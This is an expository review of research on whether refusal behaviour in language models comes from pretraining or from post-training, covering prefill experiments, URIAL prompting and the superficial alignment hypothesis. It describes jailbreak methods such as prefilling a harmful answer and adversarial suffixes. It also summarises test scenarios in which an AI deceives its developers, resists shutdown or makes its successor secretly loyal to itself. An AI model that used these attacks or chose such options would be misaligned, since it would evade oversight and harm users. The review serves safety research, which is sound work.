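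Whether chat training strengthens an existing refusal mechanism may also depend on the kind of training. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three post-training methods on three models. Training on chains of reasoning that justify a safety decision consistently produced a distinct kind of refusal computation. It is therefore too broad to say that chat training strengthens an existing mechanism. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that some base models already contain mechanisms that can produce refusals.

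### An opening phrase that makes a base model safe

A much simpler experiment also shows that refusal is latent in base models. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) sent two base models 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI test set and had GPT-4 judge whether the answers were harmful. They then wrote the first few words of each answer and let the model continue.

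| Harmful answers | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| Base model, answer starts "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| Base model, answer starts "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| Base model, answer starts "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Chat model | 0% | 2.1% |

For Llama-2-7B, the longest phrase produced 97% of the improvement that chat training did. For Gemma-7B, it did slightly better than chat training. Qi and colleagues attribute this to a pattern that a model can learn from ordinary writing, where text that starts with a refusal rarely goes on to fulfil the request.

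Their chat models seem to rely on the same pattern. Llama-2's chat version began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests. Qi and colleagues also compared the chat and base models' predictions for each token of a harmful answer, and found that they differed by far the most in the first few tokens.

Refusal training has to teach a chat model to refuse harmful requests and answer others normally, which a fixed five-word opening can't do. Qi and colleagues started every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and tested only harmful requests, so their result doesn't show that the phrase can replace refusal training. A model that starts every answer this way would presumably turn down yoga questions as well, so the difference-in-differences could be close to zero.

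In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) tested whether a model needs training on harmful requests to choose between answering and refusing. Supervised fine-tuning normally uses pairs of requests and responses. They deleted the requests and trained base models on the responses alone, which included 1,000 ordinary answers and 100, 200 or 500 refusals.

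These models still refused unsafe requests far more often than models trained without any refusals. Their refusal rates approached those of models trained on full pairs, although they needed more examples. They also wrongly refused about as many harmless requests as the models trained on pairs, so they weren't just refusing more of everything. This ablation shows that the pairing between requests and refusals contributes fairly little.

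Pretraining deserves only part of the credit, because the refusals in the training data explained the safety policy behind them. When a refusal includes the reason for not helping with a weapon, training on it also teaches the model that weapons are off limits. Training on refusals without explanations would be a cleaner test of what the model had learned in pretraining.

### Why the default rates differ

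The studies give very different default rates. In the table, "safe" means a refusal in the first two rows and any answer that GPT-4 judged harmless in the last two.

| Base model | Test | Default rate | After chat training | Effect (points) | Share of possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of three models | JailbreakBench, opening phrase | 48% | 90% | 42 | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench, opening phrase | 21% | 98% | 77 | 97% |
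| Llama-2-7B | HEx-PHI, harm judge | 31.4% | 100% | 68.6 | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | HEx-PHI, harm judge | 14.6% | 97.9% | 83.3 | 98% |

Scoring is one possible reason, because phrase matching only looks for certain words. An and colleagues list cases that simple refusal detection gets wrong. Some answers refuse at first and then provide the dangerous information anyway, and phrase matching would count many of these as safe. Others never refuse outright but steer the user towards something safer, and phrase matching would fail to count many of these as safe. An and colleagues therefore used a language model with detailed instructions as their judge. It correctly classified 98% of 120 test answers, half of which were tricky cases.

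Arditi and colleagues reported a harm judge's score alongside phrase matching. Such a judge counts the nonsense that base models often produce as safe, so it should give them higher default rates than phrase matching does. Its rates were instead lower than the 48%, so either many responses that looked like refusals went on to comply or the studies differed in some other way.

Something besides scoring clearly affects the results, because the first two rows of the table use nearly the same scoring and are still 27 points apart. Their models and requests differ, and HEx-PHI uses yet another set of requests, spread over 11 categories of harm. Because the rows differ in several ways at once, we can't tell from them how much each factor contributes.

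The prompt may have the most influence on whether a base model refuses. When the four researchers used the official chat format, Gemma 2's base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense. They had to change the label for the model's turn from "model" to "assistant" and add colons before it gave usable answers. The word "assistant" could itself increase refusals, since a polite assistant in a story is more likely to object to a crime than a henchman is.

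One of the researchers later tried Pythia 12B, an older base model. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt opened with Vicuna's description of a helpful and polite assistant, it refused 100%, though many of these refusals were statements of inability or confusion. The model had no extra training, and nothing in the prompt was about safety. Because a base model's default refusal rate depends on the prompt, a paper that reports one should also print the exact prompt.

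### Base models that have read other chatbots

These base models may already have received some safety training indirectly, which is a serious objection to using them as untreated models at all.

People have posted ChatGPT conversations online since its release in November 2022, so web text collected after that date will include examples of an AI assistant politely refusing harmful requests. Some developers also add such material on purpose. According to the Qwen2 technical report, Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to filter Qwen2's pretraining data and write some of it, and the data included instructions with answers. The report says that previous Qwen models also had instruction data in pretraining, so Qwen 1.5 probably did too.

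Filtering, one of several kinds of deliberate safety work in pretraining, can have a similar effect. Google removed some text from Gemma 2's pretraining data to make unsafe output less likely. If the filter removes text in which someone asks for something harmful and gets it, refusal becomes a more likely continuation of such a request.

A vaccine can look less effective than it is in a trial if the unvaccinated group lives among vaccinated people, because fewer of them get infected. The safety training of ChatGPT and other chatbots may similarly have indirectly raised the base models' default refusal rate. The 42 points would then still be a fair estimate of what chat training added to these base models, but they would understate what refusal training has achieved overall, because that training would also account for part of the 48%.

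The four researchers tested LLaMA 1 because of this objection. Meta collected all of the model's web text before November 2022, and the rest of its training data, such as books and code, was unlikely to contain ChatGPT-style refusals. LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests, so a base model can produce refusals without having been trained on ChatGPT's.

Other results also suggest that contamination isn't the whole explanation. Pythia's training data predates ChatGPT too, and it refused 13%. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B has a knowledge cutoff of September 2022 and Gemma-7B one of 2023. If contamination were the main influence on the default rate, Gemma should have been the safer base model. It gave harmful answers considerably more often. (The two come from different developers, so this is weak evidence.)

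### Incompetent refusals

LLaMA 1's refusals were often short and blunt, whereas the chatbot Vicuna gave long, moralising explanations. When the researchers added the direction extracted from LLaMA 1 itself, the model often produced what they call an *incompetent refusal*, a reply that it didn't understand or couldn't help. People often write such replies online, which may be how the model learned them.

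Phrase matching can't distinguish refusals due to a lack of ability from refusals on principle, because both may start with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The two kinds do seem to differ inside a model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of refusals. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to the directions for refusals based on a lack of ability.

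The transfer experiments also gave different results with LLaMA 1 and Vicuna. Adding either model's direction still produced refusals, but removing either one did not noticeably reduce LLaMA 1's refusals. Removing Vicuna's own direction reduced its refusals, but removing LLaMA 1's direction from Vicuna did not. For this pair, chat training seems to have created a different refusal mechanism, as Du and colleagues also found in newer models.

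LLaMA 1's refusals may not have been a response to harm. It refused about half of the harmful requests. The three base models refused 3% of the harmless requests on average, so LLaMA 1 can't have refused more than about 10% of those. But requests for malware or a plan for a crime are also harder than requests for health tips, and a model that says "I can't" whenever a task looks difficult would show the same pattern. Testing LLaMA 1 on harmless requests of equal difficulty would help to settle this.

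It is also unclear why LLaMA 1 behaved differently from the newer models. It was not trained on ChatGPT's output, but it was also less capable and sometimes just repeated the instruction, and pretraining methods have changed since. A better test would be to pretrain two models that differ only in whether their data includes chatbot transcripts, and compare how often they refuse.

### Recognising harm without refusing

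To refuse selectively, a model has to recognise harmful requests and then decline them. Recent work suggests that base models can already recognise many of these requests.

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 base models of 1 to 27 billion parameters with their chat versions. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes already worked on the base models and did not systematically improve after post-training.

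Weng and colleagues then measured how much each part of the network pushes the model towards refusing. They converted the activations before and after each part into scores for possible next words, and checked whether that part favoured words that begin a refusal over words that begin a helpful answer. They subtracted the average push for harmless requests from the average push for harmful ones, which left only the push specific to harm.

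By this measure, post-training strengthened refusal in all 18 pairs. The change was largest in the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. The MLPs pushed towards refusal words 1.10 times as strongly as towards matched control words in the base models, and 4.20 times as strongly in the chat models. The base and chat models received differently formatted inputs, which can affect activations, but the increase also appeared in all six pairs that the team rechecked with identical inputs.

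A successful probe may still be detecting something cruder than harmfulness, such as alarming vocabulary. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, controlled for this with a classifier given only the text of the request. The measure was AUC, the probability that a random unsafe request scores higher than a random safe one, where 0.5 is chance.

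On XSTest, whose safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words, probes on four base models scored 0.88 to 0.93, while the text classifier scored 0.73. The probes also worked on the models' chat versions without retraining, with almost no loss. On a second set of requests, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier scored 0.64. The probes also flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. The base models represent more than vocabulary, but the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. All four base models are also recent enough that their training data included many chatbot transcripts.

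Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, show that a model's ability to recognise harmful requests does not guarantee that it will refuse them. They fine-tuned eight chat models on ordinary data such as general instructions, code and maths problems, producing 138 versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. A probe trained on the original chat model, and applied at the last token of the request, still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

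The change appeared a few tokens later, at the last position before the answer starts. The gap there between harmful and harmless requests, measured relative to the spread of the scores, shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions that had become more compliant, and 87% in the others. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, since a probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. The probes were less accurate on requests from other sources, even in the original chat models.

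## Assistant behaviour obtained by prompting an untuned model

If a base model already recognises harmful requests, written instructions may be enough to make it refuse them. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) put the same page of text before every request to a base model, a method they call URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment"). They compared the base model's answers with those of models that had been through supervised fine-tuning, sometimes followed by RLHF.

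### Ranking the tuned model's words

The idea came from a comparison of base and tuned models, one token at a time:

1. Send a request to the tuned model and record its answer, always taking the most probable next token.
2. At each position in that answer, give the base model the request and everything the tuned model had written so far.
3. Sort the base model's predictions for the next token by probability, and find the rank of the token that the tuned model chose.

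When asked who created Superman, Llama-2's chat version described the creators as two American comic book "artists". The base model's most likely word at that point was "writers", with a probability of 58%, while "artists" ranked third at 13%.

Across 1,000 requests, 77.7% of the tuned model's tokens were the base model's first choice and 92.2% were in its top three. Words that carried facts mostly ranked first. The words that ranked lower were mainly stylistic, such as "Hello" and "However", but also included words used in refusals and disclaimers, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The two models differed most near the start of an answer.

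These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model always continues text that the tuned model has begun. After "I'm sorry, but I", even a base model will probably write "cannot". Without that text, it would have to generate the opening too. If the models had a 77.7% chance of agreeing on each token, independent of the others, they would agree on all of the first ten only 8% of the time, and the true figure should be lower because disagreements cluster at the start. Only 200 of the 1,000 requests were harmful, so the averages mostly describe answers to ordinary requests.

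Changing a few tokens can also make a large difference. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On competition mathematics, their predictions were almost identical at over 83% of token positions with one training method and over 98% with another. Putting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers recovered the gain in accuracy, and the reverse swap removed it. Refusals also seem to depend on a few tokens, given how much a fixed opening phrase changed base models' answers to harmful requests.

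### Safety scores with and without the prompt

The URIAL prompt opens with a system prompt that describes a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, forbids harmful content, and permits the assistant to refuse. Three sample exchanges follow. In one, a user asks how to torture a friend who stole money and gets a sympathetic refusal. The others are about questioning a suspect lawfully and about renewable energy. The whole prompt is 671 words long. A longer version has eight examples, including a second one about safety, and a shorter version keeps only the one about renewable energy.

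Half of the 200 harmful requests came from Ganguli and colleagues' red-teaming data, and half from another set of malicious instructions. ChatGPT scored each reply from 1 (highly unsafe) to 5 (completely safe). The bare template in the table only marks where the request ends and the answer begins.

| Average safety score | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, bare template | 1.57 | 1.50 | not reported |
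| Base model, ordinary examples | 1.97 | not reported | not reported |
| Base model, examples similar to each request | 2.17 | not reported | not reported |
| Base model, URIAL with one example | not reported | 4.88 | not reported |
| Base model, URIAL with three examples | 4.29 | 4.96 | 4.92 |
| Base model, URIAL with eight examples | 4.97 | not reported | 5.00 |
| Developer's tuned version | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.75 |

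Meta used RLHF on the Llama-2 chat models, whereas Mistral's tuned version had only supervised fine-tuning.

An average score can hide a few very bad replies, but it limits how many. With three URIAL examples, up to 35 of Llama-2-7B's 200 replies could have scored 1, and with eight examples at most one could. With the bare template, the average was 1.57, so at most 28 replies could have scored 5. That low average wasn't just the result of nonsense replies, because the judge was instructed to give a 3 to replies that are neither safe nor unsafe, and at most 57 replies could have scored 3 or more.

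The two rows with other kinds of examples serve as controls. Showing Llama-2-7B ordinary exchanges, or exchanges similar to the request, raised its score by only 0.4 to 0.6 points. Most of URIAL's effect therefore comes from what it adds to ordinary examples: the system prompt, the polite and structured style, and the sample refusal. The 70B model did well with a single example, which was about renewable energy and contained no refusal. The system prompt was the only text that mentioned harm, so it probably accounts for much of that result. A test with the system prompt alone would have settled this.

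On the 800 ordinary requests, URIAL with three examples raised Llama-2-7B's helpfulness from 3.05 to 4.22, slightly above the chat version's 4.10, so the prompt didn't work by making the model reluctant to answer everything. Lin and colleagues also give a single example in which a user wanted a twist for a murder mystery. Llama-2-70B's chat version refused on safety grounds, while the prompted base model suggested ten twists.

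### Two readings of the same scores

With the bare template, tuning greatly changed the models' default behaviour. Llama-2-7B's score rose from 1.57 to 5.00, which is most of the scale. This model was not already harmless before tuning, so the improvement should be credited to tuning.

The URIAL scores show that, at least on this test, the base models could already answer safely when prompted, without tuning. Eight examples gave Llama-2-7B 99% of the improvement its chat version showed, and a system prompt with one example gave the 70B model 97%. This fits the finding that probes can detect harmful requests in base models, because a 671-word prompt can't list every such request and the base model has to recognise the rest itself.

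The two readings are compatible because they use different baselines. Tuning improved Llama-2-7B by 3.43 points compared with doing nothing, but by 0.03 points compared with an eight-example prompt. The smaller difference matters to a developer deciding whether to use a prompt instead of tuning or unlearning, and the larger one matters to someone who wants to know how a model behaves without an added prompt.

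### How far to trust the safety scores

Lin and colleagues ran each tuned model with the system prompt its developer recommended, so Llama-2's chat version had safety instructions as well as tuning. URIAL's system prompt is adapted from those instructions. The chat version scored 5.00 with tuning and a system prompt, while the untuned model scored 1.57 with neither. Some of the 3.43-point difference may come from the system prompt, and testing the chat version without one would show how much.

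Lin and colleagues borrowed from a system prompt that Meta's staff wrote for a tuned model, and they styled their sample answers after ChatGPT's. Their prompt therefore relies on what other people had learned by tuning models. The experiment shows that the base models could behave like a safe assistant, but it doesn't show that anyone would have known how to prompt for that behaviour without having seen such an assistant.

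The judge is another weak point, because the two human checks provide little evidence that the safety scores are accurate. People approved 94.1% of a sample of GPT-4's explanations for its scores, but ChatGPT did the safety scoring. People also compared pairs of answers to 100 requests drawn at random from the full set, but only about 20 of those would be harmful.

Style can badly mislead an LLM judge. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on 1,000 general chat examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The chat copy solved 14.7% of the problems in a maths test and the maths copy 46.5%, yet GPT-4o preferred the chat copy's answers in 84.4% of cases and the maths copy's in 0.24%. URIAL produces the same chatty style. This bias towards style is less of a problem for safety, because the judge should usually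 reward a polite refusal. But a reply that starts with a disclaimer and then gives the harmful details might score too well.

A second team, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), found a similar effect on other requests in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They tested URIAL on harmful requests from AdvBench, using a harm score on which 1 is the best result. Llama-2-7B scored 3.84 without the prompt, 1.29 with URIAL and 1.00 after chat tuning. The 13B model scored 4.34, 1.23 and 1.00. URIAL achieved about 90% of the chat models' improvement at both sizes. This makes it unlikely that the original result depended on its particular 200 requests or its one judge.

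The most serious gap is that both tests used fixed requests, with no attacker rephrasing them after a refusal. Anthropic's crowdworkers did keep trying, and they had about as much success against a prompted model as against a plain one. URIAL also seems to work less well as a conversation goes on. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested it on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored out of 10. With URIAL, the Llama-3-8B base model scored 6.84 on the first turn and 4.65 on the second, compared with 8.29 and 7.42 for the tuned version.

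Those scores measure the quality of the answers, and Zhao and colleagues leave safety to later work. Still, a prompt that stops working after one exchange would be a poor defence against someone who keeps asking. Extending URIAL's examples to two turns helped somewhat, raising Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44 in the team's tests.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Lin and colleagues see their results as strong support for the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) had proposed a few months earlier in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already write many kinds of text, and tuning makes it write the kind an assistant would. Zhou and colleagues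 add the corollary that, if the hypothesis is true, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a model. Because the hypothesis is vague, a forum post titled *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* attacks the corollary, which is easier to test.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a small set of examples is enough to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. They fine-tuned a 65B LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning. People judged the resulting model, LIMA, to have given a response as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons.

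Thirteen of LIMA's 1,000 training examples showed the assistant partly or fully refusing a request. After tuning, LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts (80%), including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. The paper gives no safety score for the same model before tuning, so we can't tell how much of that 80% is due to the 13 examples.

The LIMA examples may have produced very little harmlessness. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on them, its harm score worsened from 3.84 to 4.63. A thousand examples that are nearly all helpful answers may mainly teach a model to comply. The base model and requests differed from LIMA's, so this result doesn't show that LIMA itself became less safe, but it does show that a small set of examples can make a model act like an assistant without making it safe.

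### Later tests of the hypothesis

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the corollary on tasks with objectively correct answers. They fine-tuned base models on up to 10,000 examples and found that accuracy grew roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to the data. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would raise accuracy by 58%. They also sorted the models' mistakes on maths and multi-step reasoning questions. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling with more examples. The corollary therefore seems to hold for style but not for reasoning.

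Safety may be closer to style than maths or truthfulness are. Chen and colleagues trained only the base model's output layer, which turns the model's internal activations into scores for each possible next token, to imitate the chat model. The modified Llama-2 models matched the chat models' perfect scores for safety and toxicity, but made only 58% of the chat models' improvement in maths and 78% in truthfulness.

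Safety could look superficial here partly because the test was easy to pass. Every request was harmful, so a layer that simply favoured refusals would also have done well.

Experiments with URIAL's examples suggest that they mostly show the model what a good answer looks like. When Zhao and colleagues removed the questions from the three examples, leaving only the answers, Mistral-7B's first-turn score on MT-Bench fell only from 6.99 to 6.94. Pairing each answer with the wrong question lowered the score to 5.04, below the 6.52 the model got with no examples. An and colleagues, who had trained models on responses alone, also found that prompts containing only responses can get base models to follow instructions.

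The 6.52 is a reason to choose baselines carefully. Zhao and colleagues found that Mistral-7B could follow instructions fairly well without any prompt, as long as they used URIAL's settings for choosing each next token. If they had run the bare model with unsuitable settings, they would have credited the prompt with an improvement that came from the settings. Lin and colleagues used the same settings for all their base models, so a change of settings didn't cause the rise in Llama-2-7B's safety score.

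The most careful defence of the hypothesis so far is a redefinition. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure how much information someone has to add to a model before it does a task well:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here T is the task, δ the target score, θ the model's weights, and P_θ a program that can use those weights. The complexity C is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target, including any prompt, training data or extra weights inside it. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when a pretrained model is available.

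Nobody can compute the shortest program that brings a model to a given score, but any program that works gives an upper limit on its length. The three base models Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. Among the shortest programs, prompts such as URIAL worked best, but the highest scores required training data or extra weights.

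This answers part of the objection by Raghavendra and colleagues. A few examples can produce most of the gain in a model's score even if the last few points need far more data, so whether alignment counts as superficial depends on the target score. The drawback is that the hypothesis is no longer simply true or false, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to choose a program length or a score at which alignment becomes superficial.

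Their results also put numbers on the difference between latent and default behaviour. The Olmo 3 7B base model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made almost no further difference. Pretraining had put a good score within reach, and post-training made it available almost for free. (The post-training data included training examples for this maths test, which could explain part of the drop.)

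Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested maths, translation and instruction following, but not safety. With URIAL prompts, Llama-2-7B scored 4.29 at 1,011 tokens and 4.97 at 2,026 tokens, which gives a rough idea of what a safety curve might look like. Both scores are for fixed requests, and a target that included persistent attackers would probably require a much longer program.

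## One post-training recipe applied to four different base models

Comparing a base model with its tuned version shows what tuning did to that model, but not whether the same tuning would have done as much for a model with different pretraining. Testing that requires varying the base model while keeping the post-training fixed. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, at an estimated cost of $35,000 per model trained from scratch.

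They were testing an idea called self-fulfilling misalignment. Web text contains a lot about AIs that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on that text and then told it is an AI may predict that it should behave the same way.

### Four corpora and one recipe

Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text, a stage called midtraining. The four corpora differ in what they contain about AI:

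- The unfiltered corpus is ordinary web text, with whatever it happens to include about AI.
- For the filtered corpus, a keyword blocklist removed documents that name AI companies or fictional villains such as HAL 9000, and documents that combine a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, and the team filled the gap by repeating other documents.
- The third corpus is the unfiltered one plus about 1% of extra misalignment stories. These are synthetic news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes the harmful option.
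- The fourth is the unfiltered corpus plus the same amount of alignment stories, in which the AI takes the good option.

The last two corpora are matched controls for each other. Their extra text is the same in amount, format and subject matter, so a difference between the two models can't come from having more text about AI.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, borrowed from OLMo 3. It consists of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO on about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

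### A test with two options per question

The test has 4,174 scenarios, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts about AI safety. Every scenario has one aligned and one misaligned option, and the misaligned one is tempting because it would help with almost any goal. In one scenario, the model is designing its own successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals.

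Claude based 2,671 of the questions on articles, essays and podcasts. The synthetic stories cover these same scenarios, with nearly 3,000 stories of each kind per question, so a model could do well on these questions by learning what AIs do in those situations. The other 1,503 questions come from a textbook, and the team wrote no stories for them. This held-out set tests whether the stories' effect carries over to new scenarios.

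Each model answered eight versions of every question, covering four wordings with the options in both orders. Both orders were used because small models often pick whichever option comes first. A model that always does so scores 50% when the two orders are averaged, the same score expected from guessing.

The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the article questions. After post-training, the team tested each model without a system prompt, with one calling it an AI assistant, and with one calling it a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

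| Misaligned choices | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, "AI assistant" | Post-trained, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Extra misalignment stories | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Extra alignment stories | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

Among the base models, filtering lowered the rate by 14 points and the alignment stories lowered it by 35.5, while the misalignment stories raised it by 6. On the held-out questions, the alignment stories still lowered the rate, to 5.9% from the unfiltered model's 39.6%, and the misalignment stories barely changed it (40.1%).

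The unfiltered base model's 44.7% is close to the 50% that guessing would produce, so it may partly reflect an inability to tell the options apart rather than a preference for the harmful one. The 9.2% is too far below 50% to come from guessing.

### What post-training added to each model

The effect of post-training is the base rate minus the post-trained rate, so a negative number means the model got worse.

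| Effect of post-training (points) | No system prompt | "AI assistant" | "Helpful, honest, and harmless" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 9.8 | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| Filtered | 0.1 | −0.5 | 3.2 |
| Extra misalignment stories | 23.9 | 24.0 | 29.9 |
| Extra alignment stories | −4.0 | −3.2 | −0.1 |

The middle column is the fairest comparison, because the base models' prompts also began by telling the model that it was an AI. The last column combines the effect of post-training with the effect of the words "helpful, honest, and harmless".

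With the longest system prompt, the post-trained model with alignment stories chose the misaligned option 9.3% of the time, but its base model was already at 9.2%. The unfiltered model, with the same post-training and the same prompt, was at 33.5%, so the 24-point gap between the two finished models comes from pretraining. Post-training seems to have made the better model slightly worse, and the system prompt then brought it back to about the base model's level. If a developer had released only the better model and reported the 9.3% figure, readers would probably have credited its post-training.

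The slip is small and, on its own, barely distinguishable from chance. Its 95% interval is roughly plus or minus 3 points, based on the variation between the eight prompt versions. But Tice and colleagues trained five other models with alignment stories, adding the stories at different stages or to the filtered corpus. Without a system prompt, all six models got worse after post-training, by between 4 and 18 points.

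They attribute this to a mismatch between the post-training data and the test. The safety examples in the data are about misuse, such as users asking for dangerous information or toxic text, while the test is about loss of control, such as an AI resisting shutdown or deceiving its developers. A model can learn to refuse a request for malware without learning anything about how it should behave when designing its successor. The mismatch would explain why post-training did so little for three of the models, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same data reduced misalignment by 24 points in the model with misalignment stories.

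That model gave the oddest result in the table. The misalignment stories made it worse than the unfiltered model before post-training but better afterwards, at 26.9% against 34.9%. A researcher who tested only finished models would conclude that stories about treacherous AIs make models safer. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. But when the team added the stories only during midtraining or just after it, the finished models were worse than the unfiltered one, at about 45%.

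### Why one stage's contribution has no single value

The unfiltered corpus and the one with alignment stories, each with and without post-training, form a two-by-two factorial design, which tests every combination of the stories and post-training. Without a system prompt, the four rates are 44.7% with neither, 34.9% with post-training only, 9.2% with the stories only, and 13.2% with both.

Together, the two ingredients lowered the rate by 31.5 points. How to divide those points depends on which ingredient is counted first:

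- If post-training comes first, it gets 9.8 points and the stories get the remaining 21.7.
- If the stories come first, they get 35.5 points and post-training gets −4.0.

Both divisions add up to 31.5. Neither the data nor the fact that pretraining happens first makes one of them correct, because they answer different practical questions. A developer that already post-trains its models and is considering adding the stories needs the 21.7, while one that already has a model trained on the stories and wants to know what this post-training would do for it needs the −4.0.

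Statisticians call this an *interaction*: the effect of one ingredient depends on whether the other is present. Its size is the difference between the two effects of post-training:

interaction = (9.2 − 13.2) − (44.7 − 34.9) = −13.8 points

If the interaction were zero, post-training would add the same amount to both base models, and there would be only one way to divide the credit. Researchers often average the two effects and report the result as the "main effect", which here is 2.9 points, but post-training did not add that amount to either model.

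This interaction remains when researchers compare the share of harm removed instead of the percentage-point change, although some interactions disappear under that comparison. Post-training reduced misaligned choices by 22% in the unfiltered model and 47% in the model trained on misalignment stories, but increased them by 43% in the model trained on alignment stories.

All these figures come from one training run per corpus. The reported errors cover variation in prompt wording, but not variation between models pretrained on the same corpus. The large gaps would probably remain if the team pretrained a second model on each corpus, but differences of a few points might not.

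### Stages that need each other

In the example above, the two ingredients together achieve less than the sum of their separate effects, but a combination can also achieve more than that sum. *Beyond Safe Data* inserts short safety judgements, called "reflections", into pretraining text, and tests every combination of including or omitting them in pretraining and post-training. In the test, an attacker writes the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and lets the model continue.

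| Unsafe answers under this attack | Ordinary post-training | Post-training with reflections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pretraining | 64.2% | 17.7% |
| Pretraining with reflections | 65.5% | 7.5% |

With ordinary post-training, the reflections in pretraining did not help (−1.2 points). When post-training also contained reflections, the pretraining reflections added 10.2 points and removed more than half of the remaining unsafe answers. Plausibly, ordinary post-training teaches the model to answer without reflections, so it no longer shows the habit it learned in pretraining.

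Another attack adds an optimised string of nonsense to the request. Against this attack, reflections in pretraining alone made the model less safe, raising the rate of unsafe answers on one set of requests from 35.7% to 60.2%. But the model with reflections in both stages had the lowest rate, 1.6%, compared with 7.4% for reflections in post-training alone. A team that tested the pretraining method only with ordinary post-training would have dropped it.

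Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a similar dependence in models of up to 3 billion parameters. They added first-person comments based on a written set of values to about 10% of the pretraining documents. This made the finished models better at following those values and more resistant to attacks, but the benefits shrank when the answers in post-training didn't come from the same persona.

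The clearest demonstration is *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which deliberately varied both training stages. Its models choose ships for trade routes in a fictional world. Some models first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and a control group on the same amount of unrelated text. All then trained on examples of the task.

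In the first version, the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice in every example. On a later test where the two conflicted, a model midtrained on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and one midtrained on profit chose profit 92% of the time, so the midtraining documents had determined the outcome. After the team replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, the model midtrained on the charter followed it only 13% of the time, despite 190 million tokens of midtraining data supporting the charter.

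In another version, every fine-tuning example showed the charter's choice, but the examples covered only five of the seven rules. On those five, the model trained on charter documents did no better than the control. On the two rules the examples left out, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53%.

### A difference that post-training hid

Post-training can also make two base models look equally safe without making them the same. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on either ordinary data or a version they had changed for safety. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers, turned the worst into dialogues in which someone refuses a request, added moral lessons, and marked harmful passages with a warning tag.

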